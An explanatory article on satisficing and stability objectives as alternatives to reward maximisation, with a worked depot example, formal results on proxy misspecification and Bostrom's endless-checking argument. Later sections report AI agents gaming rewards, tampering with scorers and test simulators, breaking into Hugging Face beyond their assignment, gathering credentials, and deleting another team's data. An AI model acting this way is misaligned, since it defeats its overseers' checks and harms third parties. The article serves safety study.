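# Satisficing and stability objectives as alternatives to reward maximisation in AI agents

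## Payoffs, satisficing and stability: the terms and a worked example

Satisficing and stability objectives are alternatives to reward maximisation, the usual way of specifying what an artificial agent should do. A maximiser picks the action or plan with the highest expected payoff, so no amount of payoff is enough. A satisficer accepts any option whose payoff reaches a set level. An agent with a stability objective tries to keep certain quantities near a target or within limits, so too much is as bad as too little. Both ideas interest AI safety researchers because an agent with no stopping point may keep pursuing a quantity long after more of it is useful. The economist Herbert Simon and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby developed these ideas in the 1950s. Simon wanted to describe how people choose with limited time and knowledge, and Ashby wanted to explain how a brain that works like a machine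 could produce adaptive behaviour.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent takes in observations and responds with actions, and whatever it acts on is its environment. Its policy is the rule that gives its action, or the odds of each action, in every situation. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent improves its policy through experience, guided by a reward: a number that arrives after each action. Kevin Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, gives the standard goal as finding the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

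$$V_{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The expected payoff is the average total reward an agent collects when it starts in situation $s_0$ and follows its policy. The total is the sum of the rewards $R$ for each action $a_t$ taken in each situation $s_t$, and the average is over all chance outcomes. For example, an order that brings in 100 points nine times out of ten, and otherwise nothing, has an expected payoff of 90.

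Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. Discounting changes when the agent prefers to collect reward, but it does not set an amount at which the agent has collected enough.

Choosing the policy with the highest expected total is both an engineering method and an old standard of rationality. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) call an agent perfectly rational if it acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given what it has observed. They add that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computing a choice takes time. Real systems only approximate a maximiser, though some do so rather well.

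A person has to write down the reward, and what people can write down is seldom quite what they want. A proxy is the measurable payoff an agent receives in place of its designers' actual aim. In online advertising, one of Murphy's examples, the system earns reward when people click, and clicks are a proxy for whether the advertisement suits the page. Murphy also describes a football-playing agent whose designer adds a reward for touching the ball. Such an agent might learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win. Goodhart's law describes the general tendency of a measure to stop tracking its purpose once someone or something optimises it.

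### A depot agent with a stock sensor

The following example, with invented numbers, shows the gap between proxy and purpose. A company puts an agent in charge of restocking its spare-parts depot. A sensor displays how many units the depot holds, and the agent earns one point for every unit displayed. The agent can choose from four plans.

| Plan | Sensor payoff | True value to the owners | Base probability |
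|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B: place an ordinary order | 60 | 60 | 0.50 |
| C: place a large, careful order | 100 | 90 | 0.29 |
| D: seize suppliers' stock and tamper with the sensor | 10,000 | −1,000 | 0.01 |

The sensor payoff is the proxy. The true value is how much the owners would value the plan if they could see all its consequences, including storage costs and ruined suppliers. A plan's base probability is how often a trusted reference, here an ordinary human manager, would choose it. The four probabilities together make up the base distribution.

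A maximiser compares only the payoffs, 0, 60, 100 and 10,000, and picks D. If its payoff were the true value, it would pick C, which would leave the owners 1,090 better off than D does. The maximiser may still pick D when the scheme's success is uncertain. If the scheme succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise earns nothing, its expected payoff is $10{,}000p$, which exceeds plan C's 100 whenever $p$ is greater than one in a hundred.

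Sensor payoff and true value rise together from plan A to B to C, so someone who had seen only those plans would have good reason to trust the sensor. Without plan D, the maximiser picks C, which is also the best plan for the owners. The maximiser goes wrong only when the payoff has no ceiling and one of the options is extreme enough to exploit that.

Plan D also inflates the average sensor payoff. A manager who follows the base probabilities has a mean sensor payoff of 159, of which 100 points come from the one day in a hundred when the manager cheats. The mean true value is only 46.1. A high sensor average is therefore weak evidence of good management, even among managers who nearly always behave well.

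Learning agents can produce much the same result as plan D. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) cites work by Osei in which a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action, games a cheap sensor. It earns close to the maximum proxy reward but never achieves the true objective.

### Payoffs that depend on the agent's own state

The depot agent has a fixed exogenous payoff, meaning a score that people set from outside and that does not change with the agent's state or the effects of its actions. The ten-thousandth unit earns one point, the same as the first, whether the shelves are empty or the building is full.

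A meal is worth a lot to a hungry animal and less to a fed one, and it may harm an overfed one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, argue that standard reinforcement learning theory assumes behaviour maximises a given reward, without explaining how the brain constructs that reward or how the animal's internal state alters behaviour. They propose that the reward of an outcome depends on how far it moves the body back toward the state it needs.

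The formula for the expected total already lets reward depend on the situation $s_t$, and a designer can count hunger as part of that situation. Keramati and Gutkin do this with a learner that works over internal and external states together. The mathematics of maximisation stays the same, but the worth of one more unit falls as the units accumulate and can turn negative. A state-dependent payoff therefore does not make an agent a satisficer, because the agent may still be maximising something that has a natural stopping point.

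### What runaway behaviour looks like

An agent shows runaway behaviour when it keeps pursuing a quantity, or pursues it faster, after more of it has stopped being useful, and does increasing harm to everything else. The definition covers only what the agent does, so an observer can apply it without knowing how the agent works internally.

The clearest example is a quantity driven past its useful range, such as stock that the depot can neither store nor sell. To recognise this, the observer needs a separate estimate of the useful range. The sensor cannot provide one because its scale always treats more as better.

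Another sign is that each order is larger than the last even though demand has not changed. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, used the word "runaway" for this kind of pattern in machines with feedback, where an effect travels round a circuit and acts on its own cause. In an unstable circuit, even the smallest disturbance grows each time it goes round. Ashby's example is a thermostat with one component reversed. If it is warmed by three degrees, nobody can put a limit on its later temperature without using outside facts, such as the melting point of its solder.

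Runaway pursuit of one goal also tends to make an agent neglect others. The depot agent might skip maintenance, then stop answering suppliers, because neither adds to the reading. Giving the neglected goal some weight may not fix this. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses a policy that combines a task objective and a conduct objective through fixed weights. If the task has any positive weight, placing a high enough value on finishing it makes the agent choose the task almost every time, even in situations where people never reward that choice. The result is theoretical, but the design it applies to is common.

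An agent may also gather resources without limit, acquiring money, vehicles and computer access well beyond what its job requires. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent that earns reward for each paperclip and converts the whole world into a factory because nobody specified the constraints. It is a thought experiment, not evidence about any existing system.

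The last sign can appear only when there are at least two agents. Two depots may bid against each other for the same parts, each raising its offer because the other has just done so, until both pay more than the parts are worth. Testing the agents one at a time may not reveal the problem. Ashby pointed out that two systems that are each stable alone can form an unstable whole, and that unstable systems can also combine into a stable one.

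None of these signs is conclusive alone. Orders also grow step by step when customers are buying more, and a new depot gathers resources quickly for good reasons. A runaway differs in that its growth continues after it has stopped being useful. The depot table describes a single choice. It can show an excessive quantity and a grab for resources, but showing step-by-step growth would require repeated choices, and showing escalation would require a second agent.

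### Simon's aspiration levels

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, criticised the "economic man" of economic theory, who attaches a definite payoff to every possible outcome, ranks them all and picks the best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a model that needs much less computation, in which the payoff takes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the aspiration level.

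In the example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. One objection is that a rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at the same time. Offers often come one after another, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Taking the first satisfactory offer then has a precise meaning.

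The rule saves a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations. A player who looks for a clearly winning position rather than the best one might need to examine fewer than 100.

Simon's general rule is stricter than the word "satisficing" now suggests. The chooser first decides which outcomes are satisfactory, then looks for an action that can lead only to those outcomes. With an aspiration level of 50, the order that brings in 100 points nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing fails Simon's rule, because it might bring in nothing. It passes the weaker test of an expected payoff of at least 50, because its expected payoff is 90. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) uses that weaker test in one of its definitions, which counts a choice as satisfying if its mean reward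 reaches a threshold.

Two other features of the 1955 model matter for machines. First, aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, which makes the search more likely to end in a choice. Second, a chooser can have several aspiration levels at once. Someone comparing jobs can require enough salary, a tolerable climate and pleasant work without deciding how much salary a warmer climate is worth.

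Reverdy and colleagues recount that Simon introduced the term "satisficing" a year later, in 1956, as a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", illustrated it with a model of foraging, and touched briefly on inventory control, which is the depot agent's task.

Simon's chooser stops early because searching takes time and effort, not because it distrusts very high payoffs. In an appendix, Simon derived the acceptance price that maximises the house seller's expected proceeds when the seller knows the odds of future offers. An agent can therefore use an aspiration level to maximise. Russell and Subramanian judged that the work had descriptive value but produced no general prescription for designing agents with limited resources.

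### Ashby's essential variables

Every species has variables that must stay within physiological limits for the animal to live, and Ashby called these its essential variables. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, whereas a fall in systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 is soon fatal. Survival can then be defined objectively as all essential variables staying within their limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there.

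Blood glucose, for example, has to stay within limits. The tissues starve below about 0.06 per cent, and other harms follow above about 0.18 per cent. When the level falls, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, the liver turns its stores into glucose, and appetite increases. When it climbs too high, insulin causes the liver to remove glucose, and the kidneys excrete some of the excess. Learned behaviour can also keep a variable within limits. A kitten new to an open fire may walk into it, or sit far off and stay cold. An experienced cat settles at a distance where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire changes.

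Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, to show that no mysterious faculty was involved. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position influenced the other three. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from centre, a switch moved to another setting, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches had 390,625 possible combinations. In a trial with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand and the magnet swung away from centre. The first new setting happened to restore stability. After a second reversal, three settings failed before the fourth restored stability and the switching stopped.

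The homeostat and Simon's house seller both try one option after another and keep the first acceptable one. Neither ranks the acceptable options. They differ in what makes an option unacceptable. Simon's seller has only a minimum price, while Ashby's cat can be either too close to the fire or too far from it.

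## How maximising a fixed payoff leads to runaway behaviour

The depot agent has no reason to protect anything its sensor doesn't measure, and good reason to use it up whenever doing so yields one more unit.

### What the payoff leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves when this kind of omission must lead to a bad outcome. In its model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. A resource constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, stops all the attributes from rising together, and each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step. The model assumes that the robot eventually drives the proxy as high as the constraint allows, or without limit if the constraint sets no maximum.

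One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy.

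Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, and nothing can fall below zero. If the system moves attention evenly from the second pair to the first, the totals change like this:

| Stage | Revenue + engagement (proxy) | Diversity + well-being (omitted) | True utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 6.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| True utility at its highest | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
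| True utility back at its starting level | 12.8 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Proxy at its highest | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The proxy tracks true utility at first, so designers who checked the system early would see both rise. True utility peaks when the proxy reaches 71 per cent of its maximum, then falls as the proxy keeps rising.

The paper's first theorem covers the last row. If the process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase the proxy and score higher, so the state would not be final. This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable.

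The second theorem gives two conditions for unlimited harm. The first is that, for any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set, which here means that they do not stretch off to infinity. Loosely, a world changed too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This condition holds, for example, when each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it requires, as it grows. The second condition is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy has a low enough floor. For any outcome, however bad, there is a floor low enough that fully optimising the incomplete proxy leads to a worse one.

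The result explains why runaway pursuit of one quantity so often comes with neglect of others, but the harm can be limited or avoided when its assumptions don't hold. If the omitted attributes cannot get very bad, the loss is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that harm is no longer guaranteed if the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, or if the person can switch it off or revise the proxy as the world changes. The theorem therefore applies most directly to a payoff that somebody writes once and never revises.

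### How search finds the proxy's errors

A proxy can also be accurate for nearly every option and badly wrong for a few. A search for the highest score finds both good options and options that the proxy overrates. This is how Goodhart's law works when nobody is trying to cheat. In the depot example, the true values of the honest plans differ by at most 90 points, while the sensor overstates plan D by 11,000, so the search will choose plan D once it finds it.

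The amount of search matters as much as the payoff. Suppose the depot agent draws several plans at random from the base distribution and carries out the one with the highest sensor payoff. The averages follow from the probabilities in the depot table.

| Plans drawn | Chance of finding plan D | Mean sensor payoff | Mean true value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0% | 159 | 46.1 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 275 | 51.2 |
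| 5 | 4.9% | 578 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1,046 | −15.1 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 6,376 | −601 |

Drawing two plans is better than drawing one, because the second draw often replaces doing nothing with an order. By five draws, the owners would be better off with no search. The sensor payoff keeps rising down the table, so someone watching only the sensor would keep adding draws.

More search does not always hurt. If the sensor misread every plan by at most five units, the plan with the highest reading would always be the best of those the agent had drawn, and extra draws could only improve the choice. More search does harm only when some errors are large compared with the real differences between options and the search finds plans with such errors.

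It is hard to find a proxy payoff whose errors are harmless. Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a pair of payoffs unhackable if moving to a policy with a higher expected total on one never lowers the expected total on the other. Across all stochastic policies, which choose actions by probability, two payoffs that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant and therefore useless as a guide. If the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, useful unhackable pairs always exist, so limiting its options can solve a problem that changing the payoff cannot.

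### A payoff with no ceiling

Even if the depot's sensor were accurate and tamper-proof, one point per unit would be a bad instruction, because the agent would always score higher by adding another unit than by stopping.

A payoff like this can also make expansion more attractive than doing the job. Suppose the agent has one lorry that brings in 10 units a day. It can double its fleet by stopping deliveries for ten days, as often as it likes. Doubling increases the total it brings in whenever more than 20 days remain. With 100 days to go, the agent does best by doubling eight times, then running 256 lorries for the last 20 days. It brings in 51,200 units, compared with 1,000 if it had made deliveries with the first lorry for all 100 days.

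Discounting does not fix this. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day and no final date, waiting ten days to expand the fleet keeps about 90 per cent of the value of each later delivery and doubles the number of deliveries. Another round of expansion is therefore always worth more than starting deliveries, so an agent that followed this comparison every time would never deliver anything. A real fleet cannot double forever, but that limit comes from the world rather than the agent's objective, and the agent may do a lot of damage before reaching it.

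Here the agent pursues its payoff at an accelerating rate and gathers more resources than its job needs, although the payoff depends only on the number of units. The formal theorems on power-seeking address how far this pattern extends to agents with other goals.

### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer could try to write a better proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information about human preferences this would require for an extremely capable agent.

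In the paper's model, an outcome $o$ is a whole course of events, such as everything a coding agent will observe while it runs a company's software. The environment $\rho$ gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. A true reward $r^*(o)$ between −1 and 1 represents the designer's preferences, but the agent receives a proxy $\hat{r}(o)$ instead. The paper calls objectives like these consequentialist because they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes the proxy without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns the true environment $\rho^*$ completely and adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

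The paper compares this agent with two baselines. The contemporary value is the best average true reward available from a policy that someone chooses with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences:

$$V_0 = \sup_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{o} \rho^*(o \mid \pi)\, r^*(o)\right]$$

The paper's example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.

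The primordial value, $\bar{V}$, is the highest average true reward the designer can get from a fully capable agent that maximises a payoff containing no information about the environment or anyone's preferences. For example, if an untrained network scored a superintelligent robot's camera images, the robot would rearrange the world to produce whatever images happened to score well. An agent this competent does more harm with the wrong goal than an incompetent one does through its mistakes, so Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value.

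The designer sets a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between the two baselines, and the paper calls any lower average true reward catastrophic. The remaining ingredient is attainability, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$. This is the chance that an agent that knows its environment could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. Theorem 1 says that a proxy which keeps the agent at or above the threshold must satisfy

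$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_{o} p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. The last factor is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares two biased coins. For coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$, it is

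$$a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

With a safety threshold of 0.5 and a primordial term, $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$, of 0.01, the divergence is $0.5\log_2 50 + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.99)$, or about 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

Those 2.3 million bits would fit in a file of about 290 kilobytes, but all of them have to be information about what the designer wants. If people supply this information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice gives at most one bit, so they would have to make at least 2.3 million choices. With an attainability of one in a billion, they would need at least 2.3 billion. The primordial term matters much less, because lowering it to 0.001 raises the divergence only to about 4 bits.

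A simplified case in the paper shows where the multiplication comes from. Every outcome belongs to one of a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the designer does not know which. The agent will find the attainable group and choose the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, an arbitrary ranking puts a safe outcome at the top of one group in a hundred. For the agent to choose a safe outcome half the time, the proxy must put one at the top of half the groups. That takes about 2.33 bits of information per group, and information about one group does not help with the others.

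The last step makes the strong assumption that true rewards are independent across outcomes. Under that assumption, a designer who learns that people would hate a blackout on Monday learns nothing about how they would feel about one on Tuesday. Theorem 2 relaxes this by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between cells, so the designer has to describe each cell only once. The bound has the same form but uses the attainability of a cell instead of a single outcome. If the most attainable cell has an attainability of one in a thousand, the 2.33 million bits fall to about 2,300.

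Marklund and colleagues doubt that real generalisation would help this much. They consider an environment without chance, in which the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all out of reach. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the bound does not shrink. If instead a cell holds a million similar outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, the agent can reach at least one of them with a probability of 63 per cent, and the bound falls below 4 bits. Applying the theorem to a real system requires knowing which case is closer to the truth, and that cannot be worked out from the mathematics.

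The theorem also assumes that what people value is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. This is doubtful, since people tend to form preferences about the world they live in. The result is best read as an account of how a fixed proxy could fail under precisely stated assumptions.

The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The designers can write a rule against this once they know about it, but they cannot list every other loophole in advance.

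This argument applies even when the payoff has a maximum. The true reward never exceeds 1, and the proxy always has a highest-ranked outcome, but an agent can still do great harm if the proxy ranks the wrong outcome highest. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, and they prove that limiting how hard the agent optimises can do better than the contemporary baseline.

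### What trained agents have done

In the classic case, described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and hit other boats, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than human players' without finishing the race. Google DeepMind (2020) explains that rewarding hits along the way changed which policy was best.

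In the boat example, the agent pushes one quantity past the point where it is useful and neglects everything else. The example does not show escalation, because the agent settles into a loop. The agent also gathers no resources, since the game has none.

A far more serious case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were language models that could run programs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were communicating on a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, more than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), a summary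 of the same title by one of the investigators, adds that they wanted this knowledge to trick the scorer or tamper with it.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* cites the full report's estimate that this was true of roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. An agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating, so the setting strongly favoured cheating.

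The incident shows more signs of runaway behaviour than the boat does. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the limits of their assignment. Some joined to obtain login credentials or shared computing infrastructure, which is resource gathering. Activity also grew over several days, but this is weaker evidence of runaway behaviour because OpenAI was launching more agents during that time.

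Even when its payoff is capped, an agent can keep working to make that payoff more certain. In this case, the agents could score no higher than a pass. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks, but they carried on because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. Most of their later effort went into making a pass more certain.

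Controlled tests have measured how often agents cheat in more ordinary work. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

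That deletion is a small case of neglect, in which the agent freed the space in a way that harmed somebody else. The rates provide little evidence about the other signs, because they measure how many runs included cheating, not whether an agent pursued a quantity further and further or how many resources it gathered.

Forbidding cheating helps only in part, and banning one method can leave the reason for cheating in place. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of security tasks with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest version listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when told not to. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's own infrastructure.

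### Whether trained agents pursue their reward

Training changes an agent's network so that behaviour which earned reward becomes more likely. It does not put the reward into the agent as a goal, so these cases do not show that the agents wanted reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued that a trained agent therefore need not pursue its training reward at all. It may have learned habits or aims that happened to earn reward, and it may keep them when the reward is gone. The boat fits this description well, because it could circle the lagoon without representing a score in any form.

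Marklund and colleagues concede that developers often stop training early and then release a system whose network no longer changes, and that such a system is not explicitly optimising anything. They leave open whether it might still behave as though it were.

Turner's objection is a good reason not to infer an agent's aims from its reward function. It is less reassuring about Goodhart's law, because training searches for policies that score well. If it finds one that does so by exploiting the scorer, it makes that policy more likely, whatever happens inside the network. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review of recent evidence, Rogero (2026) finds that successful cheating during training reinforces the behaviour. The agent may then keep cheating out of something closer to habit than desire.

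In a new situation, an agent with a habit repeats what worked before, whereas an agent that pursues its score looks for new ways to raise it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were pursuing their scores, at least while the test lasted, since many of them reasoned at length about a scorer they had never seen. Yet METR also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is odd for agents that care only about their own scores. Some of those agents already expected disqualification, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

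Differences between models also suggest that score-seeking is not inevitable. A range from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent is very wide for systems built with broadly similar methods. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found smaller differences in its security tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent of 475 runs each. AISI says these are lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's view that training techniques strongly influence cheating and that capability alone does not explain it.

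An agent that does not pursue reward is not necessarily safer. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, so they had learned more than to seek high scores.

### Whether harm requires exact maximisation

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that a true maximiser could exist. The argument starts from Ashby's view that reaching a goal means keeping many connected variables within limits. Because the variables interact, an agent must judge them in combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. A hundred variables with ten levels each have $10^{100}$ combinations, more than any physical computer could evaluate. Heylighen therefore concludes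 that nobody can write down or compute a complete utility function for the real world. On this view, the scenario in which almost any goal drives a superintelligent agent to acquire resources and protect itself cannot arise.

The premise about complete utility functions is plausible, and it is one of the best explanations of why designers fall back on proxies. Heylighen warns that a simple measure of value leaves out countless unstated constraints. But the depot agent only had to count units, which is easy, rather than compute everything its owners care about. Finding the best possible plan for raising the count may well be impossible for any computer, but the agent can do harm with a plan that merely scores well and is bad for everything else.

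Such plans can be easy to find. The depot agent's average true value turned negative after ten random draws. In the recommendation example, true utility starts to fall at 71 per cent of the proxy's maximum and drops below its starting level after 91 per cent. The boat agent circled without having or needing proof that this was the best policy in the game.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the related point that their result holds whatever algorithm the robot uses. Heylighen could fairly answer that they still assume the robot pushes the proxy to its limit, which a real agent in an open world may never do. The objection is stronger against Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues, which assumes an agent that knows its environment perfectly and finds the exact maximum. Nobody will build such an agent, and the theorem does not show how far short of it a real one must fall to be safe.

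Heylighen also argues that language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from the people who prompt them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are consistent with this, since their goal came from a test that OpenAI had set them. They broke into another company's systems even though they were far from computing an optimal plan and were wrong about how the scorer worked.

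## Thresholds and capped rewards

The depot's owners could try to prevent this by telling the agent how much is enough. But a designer can interpret an instruction such as "get 90 units into the depot" as at least three different objectives. In the definitions below, $u$ is the payoff a plan actually produces, $t$ is a threshold and $c$ is a cap.

- A threshold satisficer accepts any plan with $\mathbb{E}[u] \ge t$, meaning that the expected payoff reaches the threshold.
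- A capped maximiser picks the plan with the highest $\mathbb{E}[\min(u, c)]$, so any payoff above the cap counts as equal to the cap.
- A probability maximiser picks the plan with the highest $P(u \ge t)$, the chance of reaching the threshold.

Only the threshold satisficer settles for good enough. The other two agents still maximise, though the quantity they maximise has a ceiling.

### The depot agent with a limit of 90

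In the original depot table, the sensor payoffs are 0, 60, 100 and 10,000, all certain. With a threshold or cap of 90, plan C (the careful order) ties with plan D (the theft and tampering) under all three objectives. Both plans exceed the threshold, both count as 90 under the cap, and both are certain to reach 90. If the payoff were the true value, only plan C would reach 90. Limiting the sensor payoff therefore removes the agent's reason to prefer plan D without giving it a reason to avoid that plan.

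The outcome therefore depends on how the agent chooses between acceptable plans. If it chooses between them with equal probability, the mean true value is −455. If it draws plans from the base distribution until one is acceptable, it picks C 29 times out of 30, and the mean is about 54. Quantilizers extend this method. If the agent takes the acceptable plan with the lowest sensor payoff, it always picks C, but only because the table has no plan that tampers with the sensor just enough to display 95.

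The level of the threshold also matters. If it is 101, plan D is the only acceptable plan, so owners who set a target slightly above what honest work can achieve are in effect asking for the theft. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a similar position when their tasks were impossible.

The objectives rank plans differently when plans can fail. Suppose plan C has a 95 per cent chance of yielding 100 units and otherwise yields nothing, and plan D has a risky version and a reliable one.

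| Plan | Chance of success | Expected payoff | Expected payoff, capped at 90 | Chance of at least 90 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B: 60 units | 100% | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| C: 100 units | 95% | 95 | 85.5 | 95% |
| D, risky: 10,000 units | 50% | 5,000 | 45 | 50% |
| D, reliable: 10,000 units | 99% | 9,900 | 89.1 | 99% |

If D is available only in its risky version, the capped maximiser and the probability maximiser both pick C, while the threshold satisficer may pick either C or D. If C is also unavailable, the capped maximiser picks the ordinary order, because it gives partial credit for 60 units. The probability maximiser gives no credit for 60 units, so it gambles on D, which is also the only plan the threshold satisficer can accept.

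This is the best case for a cap. An uncapped maximiser prefers D to C whenever D has more than a 0.95 per cent chance of success, and the cap raises that figure to 95 per cent. But the capped maximiser's choice then depends entirely on which option is more reliable. Tampering with a sensor can easily be more reliable than waiting for a lorry, and if the reliable version of D is available, both the capped maximiser and the probability maximiser choose it.

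### Bostrom's argument about endless checking

An agent that values reliability can always seek more of it. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the agent has apparently made them, becoming more certain that there really are ten is always worth more to it than stopping. It may therefore redirect most of the available resources to infrastructure, a failure that Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion.

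Suppose the depot agent is a probability maximiser that is 99 per cent sure it has 90 units. Each time it recounts the stock and replaces anything missing, it halves the remaining doubt. After ten recounts the doubt is about one in 100,000, and an eleventh would halve it again. When recounting no longer helps much, the agent can buy better sensors, hire guards or build a second depot. Each step adds less than the one before, but as long as a step adds something and the agent loses nothing by taking it, the agent has no reason to stop. A capped maximiser has the same problem, since any doubt about the stock lowers its expected capped payoff.

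The argument holds only if checking can change the result. Recounting paperclips is useful only if the agent can still correct a shortfall, and a deadline can remove that possibility. If the owners need 90 units on Friday, nothing the agent does on Saturday can affect whether it succeeded. The summary lists short time horizons among the possible remedies, but they do not help before the deadline, when the agent may order from five suppliers and post guards at the gate. "As soon as possible" is a weaker limit than a deadline if late success still counts, because the agent can keep checking after delivery.

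The argument also assumes that further effort reduces the payoff little or not at all. If success is worth 1 and each recount subtracts 0.0001, the depot agent stops after six recounts, because a seventh would add only about 0.00008. This is a good reply when the payoff accounts for every expense and harm that matters. If it includes the agent's electricity bill but not the harm of taking over other people's computers, the agent still has a reason to take them over. In that case, the designer again has to list everything people care about.

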